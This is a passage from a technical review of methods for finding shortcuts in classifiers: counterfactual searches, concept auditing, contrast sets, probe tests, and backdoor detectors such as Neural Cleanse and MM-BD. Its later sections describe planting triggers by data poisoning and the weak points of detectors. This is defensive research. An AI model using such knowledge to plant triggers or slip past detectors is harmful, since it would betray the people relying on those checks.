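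| Follicles | Layers of cells in rat ovaries | Size of the follicle | 65.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 |

The follicle images came from an industrial toxicity test, and their shortcut, follicle size, was already in the data. Of 1,507 follicles, 776 were small and at the early "primordial" stage, and 459 were large and growing. A rule based only on size would therefore classify 82 percent of the images correctly, although biologists define the stages by the follicles' cell layers.

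The counterfactuals changed the background, the tag or the follicle size before correction, and the square, the facial expression or the cells afterwards. CFKD also worked when the shortcut matched the label in every training image, because it generates the missing combinations, which methods that reweight existing images can't do.

The comparison gives both CFKD and the other methods an advantage. The other methods that needed to know which images contained the shortcut received perfect information about this. CFKD received judgements, which in most experiments came from an "oracle", another network trained on data from which the researchers had removed the artificial correlation. Someone with such data could train the classifier on them directly, so the table shows how well CFKD can do with very good judgements, but not how hard they are to obtain.

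The researchers tested human judgement only on the Square dataset, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. The human teacher improved the classifier, though less than the oracle did. With random judgements, the classifier did no better than chance, which shows that the gain came from the judgements and not just the extra images. But judging a square is much easier than judging a follicle, so the result may not carry over to medical images.

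Bender and colleagues decide when to stop using "feedback accuracy", the proportion of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. Validation accuracy is a poor guide because the validation images usually contain the same shortcut. If 70 of 100 counterfactuals change only the background, feedback accuracy is 30 percent, however high the validation accuracy is.

Delzer and Bender compared correction methods and found CFKD the most consistently effective. Both had worked on CFKD, so this isn't independent confirmation. They also found that tuning was unreliable when the validation data contained few images that break the shortcut.

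### Pushing errors back across the boundary

Every misclassified image is on the wrong side of the decision boundary. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) push such images back across the boundary and look at which concepts change. Their method needs an auditing dataset with correct class labels, but it doesn't need labels for the shortcut.

For each class, they cut patches from the images that the network assigns to it and record the activations in the last hidden layer. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates these activations as weighted sums of a few concept vectors, with weights of zero or more. They treat a concept as active in an image if its weight is above zero.

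Next they take the class's false negatives, which are members that the network missed, and its false positives, which are images that it wrongly assigned to the class. They change the activations a of each one by a step that reduces the loss L:

a′ = a − d · ∇L.

A concept's score is the average of the increase in the share of false negatives where it is active and the decrease in the share of false positives where it is active. Suppose a sea background is active in 20 percent of missed waterbirds before the step and 90 percent after it, while among landbirds mistaken for waterbirds it falls from 80 to 10 percent. Both changes are 0.7, so the score is 0.7, above the threshold of 0.55 that Vitry and colleagues use to flag a shortcut.

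The link with the decision boundary is very close. Only averaging and a linear step normally follow the last hidden layer of the networks they used for photographs. With two classes, the gradient step is therefore

d · p · (w_y − w_l),

where p is the probability of the wrong class l, and w_y and w_l are the weights of the correct and wrong classes. This is a step along the boundary's normal. Vitry and colleagues set d to 20,000, so the step probably swamps the image's original activations. Which concepts are active afterwards then depends mostly on the normal, while the errors themselves show where those concepts were present or missing beforehand. A concept scores highly if it counts as evidence for the class, is missing from most false negatives and is present in most false positives.

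A proper feature that the network detects poorly could fit the same description. If feet count as evidence for "waterbird" and many waterbirds have hidden feet, the network will miss those birds. The score cannot distinguish this case from a shortcut, so a person still has to look at the patches where the concept is most active.

Vitry and colleagues tested the method on datasets with known shortcuts that matched the label in 95 percent of training images. On Waterbirds, concepts that scored above 0.55 reliably came from the background. Removing the flagged concepts from the activations, without retraining, raised accuracy on the worst group from 45.9 to 63.8 percent. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7 percent. On CelebA's blond-hair task, accuracy on the worst group rose from 43.4 to 53.8 percent. The random control averaged 45.4 percent, but it varied so much between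 runs that this comparison is weaker.

The flagged CelebA concepts included hair length and shape, eye make-up and background colour. They did not correspond to gender, and their average correlation with it was only 0.16. A patch shows one part of a face, so it may be too small to capture a property spread over the whole face.

In the extended version of *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, results on coloured MNIST digits show that finding a shortcut is easier than removing it. The flagged concepts matched the colours well, but removing them lowered the worst group's accuracy from 31.2 percent to between 15.0 and 30.4 percent, depending on the auditing dataset. The colour directions may also have contained information about the digits' shapes. The method never flagged grey, the shortcut for the digit 9. The network may have defaulted to 9 when no other colour was present, in which case there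 was no "grey" concept to activate.

### Contrast sets for text

A person can often change the meaning of a text by replacing a few words, although words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, which experts create by making small edits to test examples, usually changing the correct label. An expert might turn "a gripping film that never drags" into "a dull film that never ends". The classifier should then change its prediction from positive to negative.

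Contrast sets reverse the procedure for images, in which researchers use a counterfactual search to cross the classifier's boundary and then check whether the true class has changed. With a contrast set, they move inputs across the true boundary between the classes and check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

If a two-class classifier relies only on something the edit leaves unchanged, such as the director's name, its prediction stays the same when the correct label changes. It is therefore right about the edited text exactly when it was wrong about the original, so a classifier that was 90 percent accurate on the originals will be 10 percent accurate on the edited versions.

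A classifier can pass this test and still rely partly on a shortcut, so testing also requires edits that keep the correct label. If adding the director's name changes the prediction but not the meaning, the boundary is too close in that direction.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) applies such tests to language models. It turns tables of every combination of a few features into sentences and has a model classify all of them, which maps the model's entire boundary on that set. It then asks the model for the smallest edit that would change its answer and checks the reply against this map. The study concludes that these self-generated counterfactuals are unreliable, so asking a model where its boundary lies cannot replace testing it.

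*J-Miner* (2026) extracts simple rules from language models fine-tuned as classifiers, then deletes the words that activate the most influential rule. With these deletions, the score difference moved in the predicted direction 12.45 percentage points more often, averaged over six tasks. The test counts any movement larger than one millionth, so most of the deletions may not have crossed the boundary.

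For grammar, a contrast set consists of minimal pairs, each made up of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one detail. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared models' choices on such pairs with the accuracy of probes for sentence structure. In three of four test suites, a successful probe did not mean that the model chose the grammatical sentence.

### Testing probes with edited text

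The same kind of edit can show whether a probe measures the concept it is meant to. Suppose T is 1 if a review praises the service, N is 1 if it praises the food, and each is 0 otherwise. The scores T and T + 0.5N both rank every review that praises the service above every one that doesn't, but only the second changes when an edit adds or removes praise for the food.

In *Decodability Is Not Validity*, Klein (2026) tested this on two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Klein trained 70 standard probes per setting on texts in which an irrelevant property matched the concept 90 percent of the time, then edited only that property. The table covers probes whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best one's. A value of 1 means the edit moved the probe's score as far as a change in the concept itself would.

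| Concept | Edited property | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative review | Use of the first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative review | Use of words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

The first person is about equally common in positive and negative reviews, at 68 and 66 percent. The probes became sensitive to it only because Klein had selected training texts in which it matched the label. When the property and the concept were independent in training, the systematic shifts mostly disappeared, although some remained for restaurant reviews.

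Choosing probes by their accuracy on texts where the concept and the property disagree also helped. When the candidates included probes trained after projecting out the property's direction, Qwen's shift fell from 0.69 to 0.34 for service and from 0.22 to 0.03 for occupation. Average accuracy hardly changed.

Some probes keep most of their accuracy when the correlation changes. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) trained probes on sentences whose probability either favoured or opposed the correct answer. When probability opposed the answer, accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points in any model. This suggests that the probes detected grammar, not just how likely a sentence was.

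To test the language model's own classification instead of a probe, an investigator can apply the same edits and check the model's answers.

### When a crossing misleads

A search can only find shortcuts that its generator can produce. Bender and colleagues repeated their correction experiments with three other search methods. The table gives the average group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | No correction | SCE | ACE | DiME | FastDiME |
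|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1 | 94.5 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 |
| CelebA, smiling | 51.4 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 |

ACE did almost as well as SCE when the shortcut was a small copyright tag, but had no effect when it was the whole background or the staining of the tissue, probably because ACE penalises changes to many pixels. An auditor who used only ACE could have taken the lack of background changes as evidence that the classifier ignored the background. Similarly, if software adds padding after the generator has produced an image, no search with that generator can reveal that the classifier uses the padding.

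A generator may also change correlated concepts together. On CelebA, counterfactuals for blond hair first added or removed make-up, although the researchers had listed gender as the shortcut. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) avoids the classifier's faults by not using the classifier. It learns what distinguishes two sets of medical images, such as patients and healthy people, and swaps only those factors. But if most patients' images come from one scanner, the scanner's traces also distinguish the sets and may change along with the disease. Pasting an object into an image, as in ICON's test on skin photographs, changes one concept at a time but works only for objects the investigator has already thought of.

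Text edits have the same weakness. Replacing "not good" with "bad" removes a negation but also makes the opinion stronger. Two language models rechecked Klein's accepted negation edits and flagged between 12 and 22 percent for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for damaging the text. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) shows how much the difficulty of making a clean edit depends on the shortcut. In its mathematics task, the shortcut is a separate sentence stating an opinion, so the edit is exact. To change a person's gender in a biography, the editing model has to find every pronoun, title and first name, including names inside email addresses.

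Several sufficient cues can hide each other. Suppose a network predicts melanoma if a mole is ragged or a ruler is present, with the score

max(h₁, h₂) − 0.5,

where h₁ is raggedness and h₂ is the ruler. For a ragged mole with a ruler, both values are 1. Removing the ruler leaves the score at 0.5, and so does smoothing the edge, so changing one concept at a time suggests that neither matters. For a smooth mole without a ruler, adding either one changes the prediction. Investigators should therefore add a suspected shortcut to images without it as well as remove it from images that have it. Searching for several different counterfactuals also helps, because otherwise the easiest change may be the only one that appears.

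Finally, someone has to recognise what changed. The 45 measurements of dogs cannot reveal that a classifier relies on the lawn behind the dogs, because no measurement covers the lawn. People can notice a change they had not thought to measure, but they may give it the wrong name. The studies differ in how far they could check for such errors.

| Study | Was the shortcut known beforehand? | Who or what judged the changes? |
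|---|---|---|
| Lapuschkin and colleagues | No | People inspecting heatmaps, followed by edits to the images |
| Wehrheim and colleagues | No shortcut tested | Automatic measurements and people |
| Bender and colleagues | Yes, in all five datasets | Mostly an oracle network, with one human test |
| Vitry and colleagues | Yes, in all three datasets | Shortcut labels and image masks, then people and an image-labelling model |
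| Klein | Yes, named in advance | Two language models and word lists |

Most of the measured successes therefore involve shortcuts that the researchers already knew about and had often added themselves, much like the planted triggers used to test defences against tampering. The horse tag and the aeroplane padding are the clearest discoveries of unknown shortcuts here. In both cases, researchers suspected the shortcut after seeing heatmaps, then edited the images and found evidence that the classifier's output depended on it.

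## Planted triggers as a test of boundary-based detection

A backdoor is a shortcut that someone deliberately trained into a classifier. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and usually labels those images with a chosen target class. The trained network still classifies ordinary images correctly, but it assigns most images containing the trigger to the target class.

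Researchers plant backdoors in their own networks to test detection methods. They know which networks have a backdoor, what the trigger looks like and which class it leads to, and they can train similar networks without a trigger to count false alarms. They rarely know this much about natural shortcuts. The detection methods receive only the trained network and sometimes a few clean images.

### Neural Cleanse

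*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) starts from the idea that a trigger creates a short route across the decision boundary. If a trigger covers 16 pixels, changing those pixels is enough to move nearly any image into the target class. Moving every image into another class should take a much larger change.

The method therefore searches for the smallest such pattern for each class. A pattern consists of colours Δ and a mask m, whose values between 0 and 1 set how far the pattern replaces each pixel of an image x:

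x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For class t, the search minimises

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean images. The loss is low when the network assigns the altered images to t, and |m| is the sum of the mask values, so a mask that fully replaces 16 pixels has size 16. The search adjusts the weight λ so that the pattern still sends more than 99 percent of the images to t. DeepFool looks for a separate change for each image, whereas here a single pattern has to work for almost all of them.

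An outlier test then compares the sizes of the patterns. It uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 · MAD).

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

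Suppose the patterns for five classes have sizes of 12, 60, 70, 80 and 90. The median is 70, the distances from it are 58, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the MAD is 10. The first class has an index of 58/14.8, or about 3.9, so the method flags it. If its pattern had a size of 45, the index would be only 1.7 and the method would miss the backdoor.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six networks with backdoors and a clean version of each. The networks were trained to recognise digits, traffic signs or faces. The highest index was above 3 in every network with a backdoor and below 2 in every clean one. The method also flagged 23 classes that were not targets in one face network with a backdoor, and 1 in another.

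For small square triggers, the recovered pattern appeared in the right place and was usually only slightly smaller than the original. But in a face network that other researchers had attacked with a different technique, the recovered pattern was in a different part of the image from the real trigger and had a size of 311, compared with 3,481. The search finds the smallest pattern that has the desired effect, which may differ from the one in the training data.

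### The maximum-margin statistic

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger replaces a small part of the image. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, avoid this assumption by measuring how far any input can raise one class's score above all the others. For each class c, their method finds

r_c = max over x of [ f_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of f_k(x) ].

Here x can be any image with valid pixel values, even one that looks like noise. The method starts from 30 random images, repeatedly changes each one to increase class c's lead, and keeps the largest lead it finds. It needs no clean images.

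r_c is a difference between scores, although they call it a maximum margin. It is neither a distance nor the margin that gradient descent tends to maximise.

A backdoor should make r_c unusually large for the target class because the same trigger appears in many training images, while natural features vary from image to image. The network overfits the trigger, which raises the target's score and lowers the others. Wang, Xiang and colleagues support this with a calculation for a linear classifier. Suppose the correct class outscores every other class by at least 5 on every training image. On a clean image from another class, that class then outscores the target by at least 5. After the attacker adds the trigger and changes the label, the target outscores the original class by at least 5, so the trigger must have shifted the difference by at least 10.

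This calculation compares the target only with the image's original class and sets no upper limit on the lead a clean class can reach. Support for the method therefore comes mainly from experiments.

The outlier test sets aside the largest lead, r_max, and fits a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution over positive numbers, to the others. If H is the fraction of the fitted distribution below r_max and K is the number of classes, the p-value is

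p = 1 − H^(K−1).

The method reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. Suppose the largest lead among ten classes is 40. If 99 percent of the fitted distribution lies below 40, p is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.09, which is too high to report a backdoor. If 99.9 percent lies below 40, p is about 0.009 and the method flags the class. The formula uses an exponent because the largest of several ordinary values is often quite high.

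### Detection and false-alarm rates

Wang, Xiang and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, with 30 networks for each attack. The table gives the percentage of networks in which each method detected the backdoor and identified its target class. "One source" means the trigger was meant to work on images from a single class, and "all sources" means it was meant to work on images from every class except the target.

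| Trigger | Neural Cleanse, one source | Neural Cleanse, all sources | MM-BD, one source | MM-BD, all sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 93.3 | 96.7 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Single-colour patch | 90.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 100 |
| Blended noisy patch | 36.7 | 33.3 | 86.7 | 100 |
| Slight change to one pixel | 56.7 | 36.7 | 83.3 | 100 |
| Faint chessboard over the image | 66.7 | 100 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

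Neural Cleanse did well on the patches it was designed for but was unreliable on most other triggers. It also flagged 43.3 percent of the clean CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 13.3 percent for MM-BD. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, Neural Cleanse flagged 70 percent of the clean networks and MM-BD flagged none, though this test included only ten clean networks.

One likely reason for the false alarms is that Neural Cleanse tests each class separately. If pattern sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of clean classes would fall below the threshold. A clean network with ten independent classes would then have a 21 percent chance of at least one false alarm. MM-BD corrects for the number of classes, but on CIFAR-10 it estimates the normal range from only nine values. It also leaves out the largest value even when there is no backdoor, which makes the estimated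 range too narrow.

A stricter threshold helps. On CIFAR-10, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 reduced MM-BD's false-alarm rate from 11.3 percent to zero and its detection rate from 91.3 to 82.3 percent. (The 11.3 percent comes from a separate analysis of thresholds and differs slightly from the 13.3 percent in the main comparison.)

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) tested subtler backdoors in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, planting triggers in as few training images as they could while keeping the attacks effective. They also added a correction to MM-BD that suppresses each class's natural features. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, from ten networks per row with five runs each.

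| Networks | Neural Cleanse | MM-BD | MM-BD with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly passed | 72 | 86 | 96 |
| Small patch, all sources | 90 | 82 | 92 |
| Warped image, all sources | 26 | 90 | 88 |
| Input-dependent trigger, all sources | 44 | 76 | 84 |
| Small patch, one source | 94 | 66 | 96 |
| Warped image, one source | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Input-dependent trigger, one source | 28 | 10 | 48 |

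An input-dependent trigger has a different pattern for each image, so no single pattern reproduces it. Warping also changes different pixels in different images. Both are difficult for Neural Cleanse to detect, and all three methods did poorly when such triggers affected only one source class. Two newer detectors, UNICORN and BTI-DBF, had higher false-alarm rates than MM-BD on CIFAR-10.

Suppressing natural features helps when an ordinary class has features so distinctive that it scores as high as the target class. Suppose a linear classifier gives an ordinary class the weights (5, 0, 0) and the target class the weights (0, 3, 4), where the third coordinate represents the trigger. Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is 5 for both classes, so the target doesn't stand out. If the search excludes each class's natural features, the ordinary class loses the first coordinate and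 its highest score falls to 0. The target class loses the second coordinate but still reaches 4 through the trigger. In deep networks, Yang and colleagues estimate the natural features from ten clean images per class and penalise the search for using them.

In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) compared how often detectors ranked the true target class first in backdoored networks. MM-BD did so in 80.0 percent of cases and Neural Cleanse in 35.1 percent. Their method, which measures how much a network's weights must change to adapt to each class, reached 86.7 percent. These figures don't include false alarms.

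MM-BD's results also depended heavily on the architecture. On traffic signs, it was right every time for DenseNet and a vision transformer, half the time for ResNet-18 and never for VGG-19. The reported error margins imply that only about six networks were tested for each combination, but a range from 0 to 100 percent is too wide to attribute to chance. *No Trust Issues Here* (2025) reports that MM-BD was about 60 percent accurate in a contest with stealthy and image-specific triggers, before the entrants extended it.

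In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a US government research programme that ran detection competitions for several years. They call trigger inversion, a family of methods that search for triggers and include Neural Cleanse, "arguably the most successful approach" in those competitions. However, methods that worked on images often failed on text. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection infeasible for large language models because these models accept too many possible inputs and their triggers can be as abstract as a topic of conversation.

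### Natural features that act as triggers

Some false alarms come from features that a clean network has learned from ordinary images. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) found a 25 × 25 pixel patch, resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, that made a clean ImageNet network misclassify 78 percent of hummingbird images. In one round of the government competitions, up to 40 percent of the 552 clean networks had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

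This makes large triggers difficult to detect. On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse began to miss white squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. Searching for larger patterns causes false alarms, because a large enough piece of any object can change a prediction. When Liu and colleagues let another scanner, ABS, search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks.

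EX-RAY tries to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. It finds the smallest set of internal activations that distinguishes two classes, meaning that swapping these activations between images of the two classes also swaps the predictions. It then finds the activations through which the suspected trigger acts, and treats the trigger as natural if the two sets largely overlap. This removed 78 to 100 percent of ABS's false alarms but increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30 percent.

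No test can separate planted triggers from natural features in every dataset. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that an attacker can use a rare natural feature as the trigger, so any such test requires assumptions about the data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that clean networks contain natural counterparts of most planted backdoors.

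A natural trigger is a false alarm in a search for tampering, but it may reveal a shortcut the network has learned. Reese and colleagues give the example of a network that associates cows with grass. However, many natural triggers are features that do belong to the class. Adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 image makes "deer" a more likely prediction, and the pattern that Neural Cleanse recovered for "airplane" in *Pick your Poison* (2023) resembled an aeroplane. A person has to decide whether a given trigger is a shortcut or a proper feature.

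Changes that improve a method's backdoor detection can also make it worse at finding natural shortcuts. If most clean photographs of cows include grass, the suppression Yang and colleagues propose would probably exclude grass from the search as a natural feature of cows. EX-RAY would probably discard it too, because grass helps distinguish cows from other classes.

### What carries over to natural shortcuts

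Both methods detect strong shortcuts more easily than weak ones. Wang, Xiang and colleagues varied the strength of a backdoor planted without mislabeling any training images. When the trigger changed 11 percent of predictions, MM-BD detected the backdoor in one of ten networks. At 65, 88 and 94 percent, it detected the backdoor in six, eight and all ten. A natural shortcut that only sometimes outweighs the proper features could also go undetected, so a clean result doesn't show that a network has no shortcuts.

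The outlier tests also work only if most classes are free of shortcuts. Neural Cleanse had difficulty with the traffic-sign network once more than 8 of its 43 classes were targets. In natural data, many classes may have their own shortcuts, such as water behind boats and grass behind cows, so none would stand out.

With only two classes, Neural Cleanse cannot flag either one. The two pattern sizes are equally far from their median, so the MAD equals that distance and the anomaly index is always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67. MM-BD would have to estimate the normal range from a single value. So neither test works on a classifier that only separates melanoma from benign moles, although an investigator could still inspect the patterns Neural Cleanse recovers.

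Some difficulties in detecting backdoors matter less for natural shortcuts. An attacker who controls the training can make a network evade MM-BD, but nobody is trying to hide a natural shortcut. Investigators also usually have clean images that contain the shortcut, whereas a planted trigger may be absent from all their images.

The closest natural equivalent of a planted patch is something like the source tag in the horse photographs, which looks similar and sits in a similar position in many images. A grassy background is much harder to represent as a single pattern, because a mask covering the grass in one photograph would cover the cow in another. Counterfactual searches with a generative model avoid this problem by redrawing each image separately. MM-BD doesn't need a common pattern, but it might flag "cow" without showing that grass was the reason. Its results on warped images and input-dependent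 triggers probably indicate how it would perform on shortcuts like grass better than its results on patches do.
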